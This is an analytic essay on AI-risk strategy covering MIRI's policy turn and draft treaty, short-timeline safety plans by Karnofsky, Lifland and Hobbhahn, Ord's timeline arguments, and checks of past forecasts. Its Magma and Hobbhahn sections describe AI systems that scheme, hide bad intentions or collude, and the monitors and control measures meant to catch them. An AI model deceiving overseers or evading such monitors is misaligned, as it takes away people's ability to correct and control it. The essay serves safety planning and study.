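Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave a fuller explanation when he announced the organisation's new strategy in 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and they had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's most visited page for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

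MIRI now put policy first, with public communication in support of it, and expected research to matter less than either. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

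Bourgon wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked even less likely to. MIRI had changed its ranking of two poor options without coming to expect that delay would work. The reasons he gave don't address Yudkowsky's old worry that frightened governments would race to build AGI themselves.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the decision in a dissent attached to the announcement, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best. This person expected more from giving company leaders and government science advisers solid technical evidence than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

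Readers also questioned the plan to enhance humans first. One thought that serious enhancement was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI probably only a few years away. Another feared that even a kind person, copied into a computer and sped up until they lived through millions of years, could destroy everyone else by accident. If the first reader is right about enhancement, governments would have to keep a halt in place for most of a century.

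The readiness to use airstrikes caused the angriest argument. One critic, who put the chance of doom below 20%, called it insane to risk nuclear war by bombing data centres in China. A defender answered that the policy might be justified even if the chance of doom was only 10–20%. Other defenders cited past air raids that had not led to war, such as Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, though they admitted that the countries attacked had no nuclear weapons.

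The defender's arithmetic can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but add five percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. For someone who puts the AI risk at 99%, the halt would remove almost 50 points of it, and for someone at 20%, it would remove ten. The reduction and the added risk balance at 10%, if nuclear war is counted as equally bad. But this calculation assumes that the threat used to enforce the halt works, and the critic's best argument is against that assumption, whatever the right p(doom) is. If a nuclear power ignored the threat and kept building, the world would have taken on the extra risk of war and gained nothing.

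### A book and a draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Clara Collier, reviewing it in *Asterisk Magazine*, objected that AI had changed completely since Yudkowsky's 2008 writing while his central argument had stayed the same. She thought that training AI on human writing, which contains human values, might count against his argument. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how people build AI. On this account, a system is hard to align because it is capable enough to do the impressive things people want from it, and harder still when nobody designed its inner workings by hand.

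MIRI's proposed treaty depends much more on how people build AI. Four members of its technical governance team published a draft with commentary in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition through a joint executive council and try to bring in every other country. Coalition members would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run.

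| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² operations | Unrestricted |

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on training new ones is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous system.

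To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would search for existing AI chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years.

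The most unusual term is a ban on some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ now, and anyone could do it without permission. Sudden advances could be worse. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought as much improvement as almost two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would therefore forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

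Members would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. This is vaguer than the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed, but it does not exclude them.

### Whether governments would agree, and who would gain power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government had the political will for such a treaty. They believe leaders who understood the danger would develop that will, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. But governments that understand the danger can still suspect each other of cheating. The inspections are meant to solve this, but they become less reliable as chips spread around the world and more countries have reason to hide some.

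A halt by only a few countries would not last. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates fall within the range of Yudkowsky's guesses about the lag, and they are why a group that wants decades of delay insists on a worldwide agreement.

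The team suggests reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with measures to build trust and make AI projects more transparent, as countries have done in arms control. This gradual approach is hard to reconcile with the team's view that governments must act before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research. After that, the team argues, governments would have to police how people use AI as well as how they train it. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. If that is right, governments have about a year for a process that took decades with nuclear weapons.

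Other critics fear the powers that a halt would give to governments, which would register chips, supervise training and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. Whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might have unrivalled economic and military power, and on the present course that could be between one and ten people. This is a good reply to someone who expects companies to solve alignment, but it has little to do with the future that MIRI thinks likely, in which alignment fails and nobody controls the superintelligence. People who share MIRI's expectation are instead comparing a risk of oppression with a risk of extinction. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues propose joint control by several countries, narrowly defined legal powers and openness about how officials use them.

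The treaty also keeps the chips, so that people can still benefit from current AI. A country that broke out of the treaty could therefore move fast. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else time to respond. But far fewer governments would sign a treaty that required this.

### Planning to succeed before the deadline

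Some researchers accept the short timelines and ask what a developer could do in the time it has. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) set out the options, assuming that the key events happen in a world much like today's. He imagined a company, Magma, that believes it could build transformative AI within a year. Magma has six months to two years to take special safety measures before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system.

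Lifland and a co-author answered Karnofsky later that year. They wrote that Magma might cause a catastrophe by deploying its own misaligned AI, but that if it held back, a less careful company might cause one. Karnofsky's plan was for Magma to align its AI, use it to prevent or defend against misaligned AI from elsewhere, and deploy it more widely. Lifland and his co-author added that Magma should help other careful developers, and that the leading companies should agree in advance to deploy whichever company's AI turned out to be best aligned.

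The most careful company will not always have the best-aligned system. In one example, a company has a 10% chance of building a well-aligned AI and its rival has a 4% chance. When the first company tests its AI, the results will probably lower the estimated chance that it is well aligned to below 4%, because the AI is probably misaligned. The company should then prefer to let its rival try, but few companies would do so without an agreement already in place.

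Their technical steps included:

- rewarding the AI more accurately and searching for unfamiliar situations in which it misbehaves;
- keeping one tool for reading the AI's internal workings out of training, so that it can later reveal whether the AI has learned to hide bad intentions from the others;
- limiting what an AI can do, for example by letting it write plans but not carry them out, or by giving it only short-term goals;
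- using AIs with very different designs to check one another, which makes it harder for them to collude.

Lifland and his co-author did not want anyone to mistake this for a promising plan. Karnofsky had hoped that even a small chance of being caught might discourage an AI from deceiving people. They doubted it, because the supervisors would also have to avoid punishing honest behaviour by mistake and know which deceptions they were likely to miss. Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and his co-author gave it 56%. Lifland also estimated that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would lower it by about 3% in relative terms, or about two percentage points. Anyone who believes these figures also has a strong reason to seek more time.

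Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, set himself an even harder problem. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming in AI models. He imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan if doing so delayed it by no more than three months. He assumed no breakthroughs in alignment and no major treaty.

Hobbhahn thought the company had to do at least two things. It had to protect the model from theft, because safety measures are worth little once somebody else can run the system without them. It also had to make sure that the first AI to speed up alignment research substantially, perhaps tenfold, was not scheming successfully. If such an AI were trustworthy, it might then do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year and make the next system safe. Hobbhahn's three months are therefore enough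 only if automated alignment research works.

His first priority was to keep the AI's written reasoning readable and honest. He would accept twice the running cost for this in ordinary use and up to five times where the stakes are high. If the reasoning stayed readable, the company should rely mainly on many cheap monitors that check reasoning and actions for signs of deception or attempts to gain power. If it did not, the company should fall back on AI control and assume the model may be scheming at any moment. He also wanted researchers to search 100 million real responses for behaviour that looks like scheming. Companies' security teams, he thought, should get each new model about three months before its release to find weaknesses in their own defences.

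Less urgent steps included finding better ways to train models to accept correction, publishing the company's safety plan, and getting its leaders to agree beforehand on what evidence would make them stop. Hobbhahn thought AI companies needed a safety culture that exists today only in the military, if anywhere, and that they probably could not build one in time. He therefore suggested planning as though most employees could not be trusted with dangerous decisions.

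Hobbhahn acknowledged that his plan has a weakness, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices to keep its models' reasoning readable. The plan has since become harder to carry out. OpenAI's chief scientist reported in 2026 that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, which would push a developer towards Hobbhahn's fallback.

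The first person to comment on the post noticed that it left everything to the companies. This commenter sketched a version for people who expect technical methods to fall short, in which they would:

- show officials demonstrations of dangerous abilities;
- find and train people to explain misalignment to senior policymakers;
- work out whether companies that have fallen behind should join the leader or campaign together for government action;
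- have plans ready for an international project, or for verifying an agreement, in case governments suddenly want one.

The commenter argued that nobody should be confident the US government would stay out of it, because governments can change course quickly after a shock, as the United States did after the September 2001 attacks.

### How much time each plan needs

| Plan | Delay it asks for | Use of the time |
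|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Indefinite; safety alone could take 30 years or more | Make humans smarter, then solve alignment |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Possibly decades | Build a record of solved alignment problems, reach expert consensus, prepare for misuse and unemployment |
| Magma, in Karnofsky | None beyond its lead of six months to two years | Align and test one company's AI |
| Hobbhahn, 2025 | At most three months | Make the first AI alignment researcher trustworthy |

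Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk, but they would not rely on that. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want governments to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if alignment proved easier than feared.

Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks* draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI control, also plans for a company called Magma. Redwood assumes that AI can automate AI research within three years at the latest and may become vastly superhuman within another year. In this scenario, Magma does not know how hard safety is, which makes an all-out attempt to shut everything down less attractive, because the attempt would help most if safety is very hard.

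An example with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be very hard, with a 1% chance of survival, or moderately hard, with a 60% chance. A worldwide halt would raise these chances to 50% and 90%, an average gain of almost 40 percentage points. Careful safety work inside the companies would add ten points in the moderate case and nothing in the hard one, for an average of five. But a campaign with only a 2% chance of bringing about a halt would add less than one point on average.

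With these figures, campaigning becomes the better choice once it has about a 13% chance of success. If alignment is certain to be very hard, safety work achieves nothing and campaigning is better however small its chance. This is close to MIRI's position, and it explains how Bourgon could put policy first while expecting it to fail. Someone less sure that alignment is very hard must estimate how likely governments are to agree to a delay, and how much a campaign would change that, before choosing between the two.

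## Planning for both early and late arrival

People choosing among these plans usually have to divide their effort before they know when AGI will arrive. A treaty campaign that needs ten years achieves little if AGI arrives in three, and a safety plan built around today's models may be out of date if it arrives in twenty.

### Which work to do early

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work does the most good. The main reason to wait is that people see distant dangers poorly. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that the real danger lay elsewhere, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and set four reasons to start early against it:

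- A community that is training specialists for the wrong risk gains more the sooner it changes direction.
- People who learn a skill early have more years in which to use it.
- Money and people can multiply. An hour's earnings, invested, might buy two hours of work in two or three decades, and an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred.
- Some research has to happen in stages, just as builders cannot put up the second floor of a skyscraper before the first.

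Ord was least sure about the last of these, the effect Soares later relied on. The business examples Ord knew of needed a head start of at most a couple of years, far less than the 25 years in Soares's example.

He thought specific research done decades ahead could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growing the field or choosing its direction could have ten times as much. If both figures are relative to the same hour of later research, an early hour of recruiting would be worth a hundred early hours of specialist research. Based on a survey of experts, he expected roughly human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, so he advised spending the next decade mostly on choosing a direction and building up skills, money and people. Specialist research would come later, apart from some early studies to check that the risk was real and to win academic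 respect.

One reader answered that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research, and that a movement may fall apart before it gets to the work. Another suggested that early researchers do a larger share of the total. A third replied that this doesn't help if they only take the easy problems and leave the hard ones to others, though it would help if early results made the field grow faster.

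The decade Ord had in mind ended in 2024, but his advice depends on how far away the danger is, which is still unknown. If AGI arrives in 2028, little time is left for slow growth, but if it arrives in 2050, a field founded now would have nearly as long to develop as Ord expected in 2014.

### Why a forecast should be wide

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord considers how to plan without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose to forecast this event because most plans have to produce results before it happens.

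Ord argues that most people should spread their probability across both short and long timelines rather than commit to either. Well-informed people disagree widely about the arrival date. Anyone confident in a narrow range must think their peers are unlikely to see the matter more clearly than they do, though a peer should do so about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

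Even forecasters known for early dates give wide ranges. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of his probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

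These figures differ so much because the distribution is lopsided. Such an AI could arrive many decades after 2028 but at most a year or two before it. Most of the probability therefore falls after 2028, even though 2028 is the most likely single year.

Ord also divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms. The forecast put a 28% probability on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on all later ones. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

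Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He points to similarly wide distributions in 2023 estimates by Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average the three.

Kokotajlo has since moved his estimate earlier, and by November 2026 he thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not before 2029. Anyone who had planned only for his previous median of 2030 would have needed a new plan within the year, but preparing for the whole range would have meant only moving some work forward.

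Ord's argument from disagreement works well against anyone who is certain of 2027 or certain of 2050. It helps less in deciding how much weight each side deserves, because the experts may not be equally reliable, and some groups have underestimated recent progress more than others. Greenblatt wrote in a comment on the essay that taking other experts' views into account makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival. He did not think the adjustment changed much in practice.

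Ord's event is also hard to define. He first describes it with examples, including AI that could take over if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. A LessWrong commenter thought these could happen years apart. Another replied that by the time AI had done the last two, it would be speeding up its own development so much that it would soon be able to take over. The first commenter then became less sure.

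When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for something measurable, Ord answered that a precise milestone would not tell people when their work has to be finished. For example, the forecast for the remote-jobs question depends largely on how hard the final 1% of jobs are to automate, which may have nothing to do with the deadline for alignment.

### A book that may come out too late

After *The Precipice*, Ord thought there was no time to write another book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan and write it, the publisher's delay and a year or more for it to influence people. But he gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. If the book would be worthless in that case and otherwise worth its full value V, its expected value is

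0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × V = 0.8V

By the same reasoning, any project keeps a share of its value equal to the chance that AI has not arrived when the project pays off. On Ord's timeline, a three-year project keeps 90% of its value and a twelve-year project keeps half. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years. If full automation of AI research is the deadline, the book keeps half its value.

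In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that a loss of 20% or even 50% is easy to outweigh if a project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Few people have a project like that. In the essay, he guesses more modestly that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for early AI.

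The sum for the book leaves out a consideration that Ord himself raises. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so an hour of direct work may do more good today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone can spend five years on the book or on urgent safety work. If AI arrives within the five years, the urgent work is worth 5 units and the book is worth nothing. If AI arrives later, the urgent work is worth 1 unit, because others would have done most of it in time, and the book is worth 3. If p is the chance that AI arrives within five years, then

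urgent work = 5p + (1 − p)

book = 3(1 − p)

The two are equal when 5p = 2(1 − p), which makes p about 29%.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Value of urgent work | Value of the book |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 29% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The book is the better choice at Ord's 20%, and the urgent work is better at Greenblatt's 50%. The two men could give opposite advice even if they agreed about the value of each project in every situation. But if the book were worth 10 units instead of 3, it would be the better choice until p reached 64%, so a rare opportunity can be worth taking even for someone with quite short timelines.

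### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Greenblatt agreed with Ord that people should have wide distributions over when AI will arrive, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He considered early arrival fairly likely, giving a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years of his comment. His other reason was leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time.

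He thinks leverage is higher if AI arrives early, partly because few people are prepared for that. A plan is also easier to design for a world that has changed little, and he thinks people reason more realistically about the near future. He also considers early arrival riskier, and he expects most work to achieve more where the risk is higher. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the safety community had paid too much attention to overly optimistic scenarios, when much of the risk lies in desperate ones.

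However, greater risk does not always leave more to gain, because doubling very low odds of survival adds only a few percentage points. Greenblatt's point holds if early arrival is dangerous but people can still reduce the danger. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, there may be more to gain in the futures with more time.

Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival carries over less well if AI comes early. If the urgent work in the example were worth 2 units instead of 1 when AI arrives late, the two projects would be equally valuable at p = 17%, and even someone with Ord's timeline should choose the urgent work.

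But some preparations for early arrival do harm if AI comes late. A LessWrong commenter objected that Anthropic and others use short timelines to justify building the most advanced AI themselves. According to the commenter, they say that it is coming anyway and that they will try to make it safe, and then they push the technology forward. Ord's example is American export controls on chips. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response, and may even be ahead. He also worries that people in AI safety will compromise their principles to please the companies and politicians now in charge, although others may be in charge by the time transformative AI arrives.

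Greenblatt said the counterargument he found most sympathetic was that much of the work should aim to make the future better, rather than only to prevent a takeover, and that such work may have more leverage if AI comes late. The research group Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) works through this idea by comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. The benefit of preventing a takeover is

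reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

Most arguments about leverage consider only how much someone can reduce the risk of AI takeover. The good they do also depends on how valuable the future would be without a takeover. Forethought guesses that this value is 30–50% higher if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a sudden early breakthrough makes it easier for a handful of people to seize control. The value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by then. So reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

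Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might be effective if AI arrives early, and should focus on that case. Funders probably can't be, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when nobody has time to train staff or start organisations. If AI comes later and develops more slowly, funders may be able to hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers. People who work on making the future better, for instance by preventing AI-enabled coups, should tentatively plan for 2045.

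These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would have to double the required reduction, to between 2.6 and 3 points.

The figures are weak. Two people estimated the value of the future on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible, and for 2027 they gave 0.21 and 0.044, nearly a fivefold difference. Both ranked 2035 highest, but they wrote that on another day they could easily have ranked the shortest timelines first. The note's general point, that a researcher and a funder with the same timeline may have good reasons to prepare for different dates, is more convincing.

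### Research or more time

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that they hedge in the wrong way, with too many trying to solve alignment and too few trying to delay AI. He thinks short timelines make alignment research less attractive because the sooner AI arrives, the less likely the research is to be ready.

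*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) had already made a similar argument about problems that would remain even if people solved alignment, such as misuse, permanent mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems. Dickens argued that research will not solve these problems if transformative AI arrives within the next decade, although most research agendas on them assume that the answer is more research. In his reply to Ord, he said he had seen almost no report address how anyone would solve them in so little time, and that the best answer he knew of was to pause AI.

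This is a strong objection to slow research that assumes an early deadline, but it doesn't show that a campaign for delay would do better. Dickens acknowledges that the choice also depends on how likely each approach is to succeed. His argument also doesn't count against research that could be finished soon, such as AI control, or against a plan to have AI systems do the rest.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further and says the exact date hardly matters, because a pause would help whether AI was two years away or fifteen. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues that people have known for at least two years that the risk is too high and too close, and that most new forecasts are irrelevant to anyone with a strong plan.

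That is less true of a campaign for a pause than of the pause itself. As Forethought points out, supporting candidates for junior offices makes more sense if AI is a decade or two away, because they need time to rise to influential posts. A campaign with two years left has to persuade the people who already hold those posts.

The expected date of AGI also matters a great deal to funding for slow projects. One forum commenter said several funders had refused to support reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to give future children advantages such as higher intelligence, because they expected AGI too soon. The commenter guessed that the funders might mean a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years. If the technology needs 20 years to help, it keeps 10% of its value on that forecast. If the chance were 40%, it would keep 60%.

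### Dividing the work between people

Ord told Wiblin that the safety community and governments should make sure somebody is working on each plausible arrival period, while individuals specialise. He said people who can achieve something now should carry on, but those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to rise to a senior post over ten years, should not give it up because AI might arrive first. He thinks it is a mistake to act as though one date were certain and let everyone else plan for the same date.

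A community gains from splitting its effort across scenarios because the most useful work on any one of them runs out. Suppose each doubling of effort on a period adds the same amount of good, multiplied by that period's leverage. The best split then gives each period a share of effort proportional to its probability times its leverage. With a 20% chance of early arrival and equal leverage, early arrival should get 20% of the effort. If leverage is five times higher for early arrival, the weights are 0.2 × 5 = 1 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival, so early arrival should get about 56%.

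People who specialize in preparing for one period have to accept that it may not be the one that matters. Ord observes that people dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes pointless. He thinks feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show the decision was wrong, since the project might have been very valuable in the more likely case. One LessWrong reader found Ord's essay heartening for people too young or too short of money to do much soon, because they could prepare for later dates instead of throwing away a career on one desperate attempt.

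### Preparing for something that probably won't happen

The community in the last example is consistent in spending most of its effort on early arrival while thinking AI is 80% likely to come later. Ord compares it to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should prepare even though an eruption is unlikely, and cannot wait for certainty, which may come only with the eruption.

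An outsider who sees most of a community preparing for transformative AI within five years may reasonably conclude that its members expect it by then. Ord notes that people who are worried about catastrophe or excited about AI often talk about the next few years because AI *could* transform the world in that time, which would matter enormously. More cautious speakers say it will more likely take 10 or 20 years. Ord considers these claims compatible and believes both. He told Wiblin that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it unlikely.

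Giving a single year adds to the confusion. Forecasters may mean their median, but Ord says most listeners take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expected this problem with *AI 2027*, which offered its scenario as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction.

A commenter on his essay asked why the scenario was set in 2027, when by its publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One of its authors explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The other authors found the year plausible enough. The commenter still thought a later year would have been wiser, because once 2027 had passed, many people would decide the authors were always wrong and ignore the warning. Another reader defended warning people about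 a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another commenter proposed replacing the single date with three, the years by which AI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving, much as American universities publish a range of admission test scores. The commenter who had questioned the date of *AI 2027* doubted that this would help, and guessed that three numbers would confuse more than nine out of ten of their friends.

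## How the pessimists' predictions have fared

The pessimists' main prediction is about a system that nobody had built by November 2026, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted it. But in 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky and others also made claims, some of which can now be checked, about how fast AI would improve, how closely competitors would follow each other, and how companies and governments would behave.

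### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which about 8% of contestants win gold. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

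In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Olympiad coordinators graded Gemini's answers by the same criteria as the students' and that the model kept to the 4.5-hour time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached only silver, needed experts to translate the problems, and took two to three days. OpenAI also announced a score of 35, but *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that the company had three former medallists do the grading. Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true.

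Both men had thought gold unlikely, so Yudkowsky was only less wrong. Christiano proposed to score them by comparing their probabilities in bits, where each bit is a factor of two:

Yudkowsky's credit if an AI wins gold = log₂(16/8) = 1 bit

Christiano's credit if none does = log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Yudkowsky therefore earned one bit, which, taken literally, means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought an increase of about 5% was more sensible, because neither man had worked hard on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change the weights only slightly. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability even higher than 16%. If so, the result doesn't favour the pessimists in particular.

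Christiano did better on a second forecast. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule was usually number 6. Both companies' systems missed that problem in 2025.

He had also said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest to overwhelming abilities, from 30% to 50%. Gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problem, would change his estimates somewhat less. So by his own standard he should have moved towards Yudkowsky's view on the speed of AI progress. But the medal is not evidence about whether alignment is hard, which is the larger part of their disagreement.

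Their broader predictions about progress have had mixed results. Companies have kept improving AI largely by scaling up the kind of system that existed in 2021, as Christiano expected. But he got the pace wrong. He then spoke of steady growth over decades, and by November 2026 he put the chance of very dangerous superintelligence within a year at one in three.

### *AI 2027* against events

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) makes far more precise predictions than Yudkowsky did. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 the project had raised this estimate to about 75%.

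| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | By October |
| Leading company's lead over its competitors | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The benchmark stood at 72% when they wrote, so it rose by about a fifth of the amount they expected. The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the authors thought gave that subject too much weight. They had also published a graph that contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can manage has grown at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace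 their model implied.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. In one survey, people expected a score of 88% on the same benchmark by the end of the year, and the best result was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to overshooting.

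The scenario has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

If the estimate for Anthropic in METR's November report is right, Lifland and colleagues calculate, AI is speeding up its own development by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. METR said the true pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. However, further automation of research could make the estimate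 too low.

The speed-up surprised many people who already worried about AI. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. Within a year, the forecast in *AI 2027* looked too fast and then, on one measure, too slow.

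### How closely competitors follow

Yudkowsky guessed that others would be able to build a lethal AGI three months to two years after the first developer could. Nobody has reported building one, so the nearest test is the gap between today's best models. The AI Futures Project estimates that the top American companies are zero to two months apart, which is less than his lowest guess. If the gap stays that small, a careful leading developer will have almost no time to wait, which strengthens Yudkowsky's deadline argument.

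The estimate is a judgement by forecasters, however, and one reader of the AI Futures Project's post doubted that a single lead still exists, since different companies are ahead at different things. Released models are also a poor guide to what companies have. METR found three recent unreleased models at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. The first was therefore still unreleased at least three months later, whereas the same reader guessed that customers got the best coding models only about a month after the companies did. If other companies have nothing similar, Anthropic's lead is larger than it appears from released models.

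Yudkowsky worried most about less careful companies, intelligence agencies and hobbyists, and a small gap between the leading companies is also weak evidence of how close those groups are. Three or four rich companies can be two months apart while everyone else is years behind. To test his claim, researchers would have to measure how soon those groups get systems with the specific abilities that make AI dangerous, and whether they can train such systems or only run someone else's.

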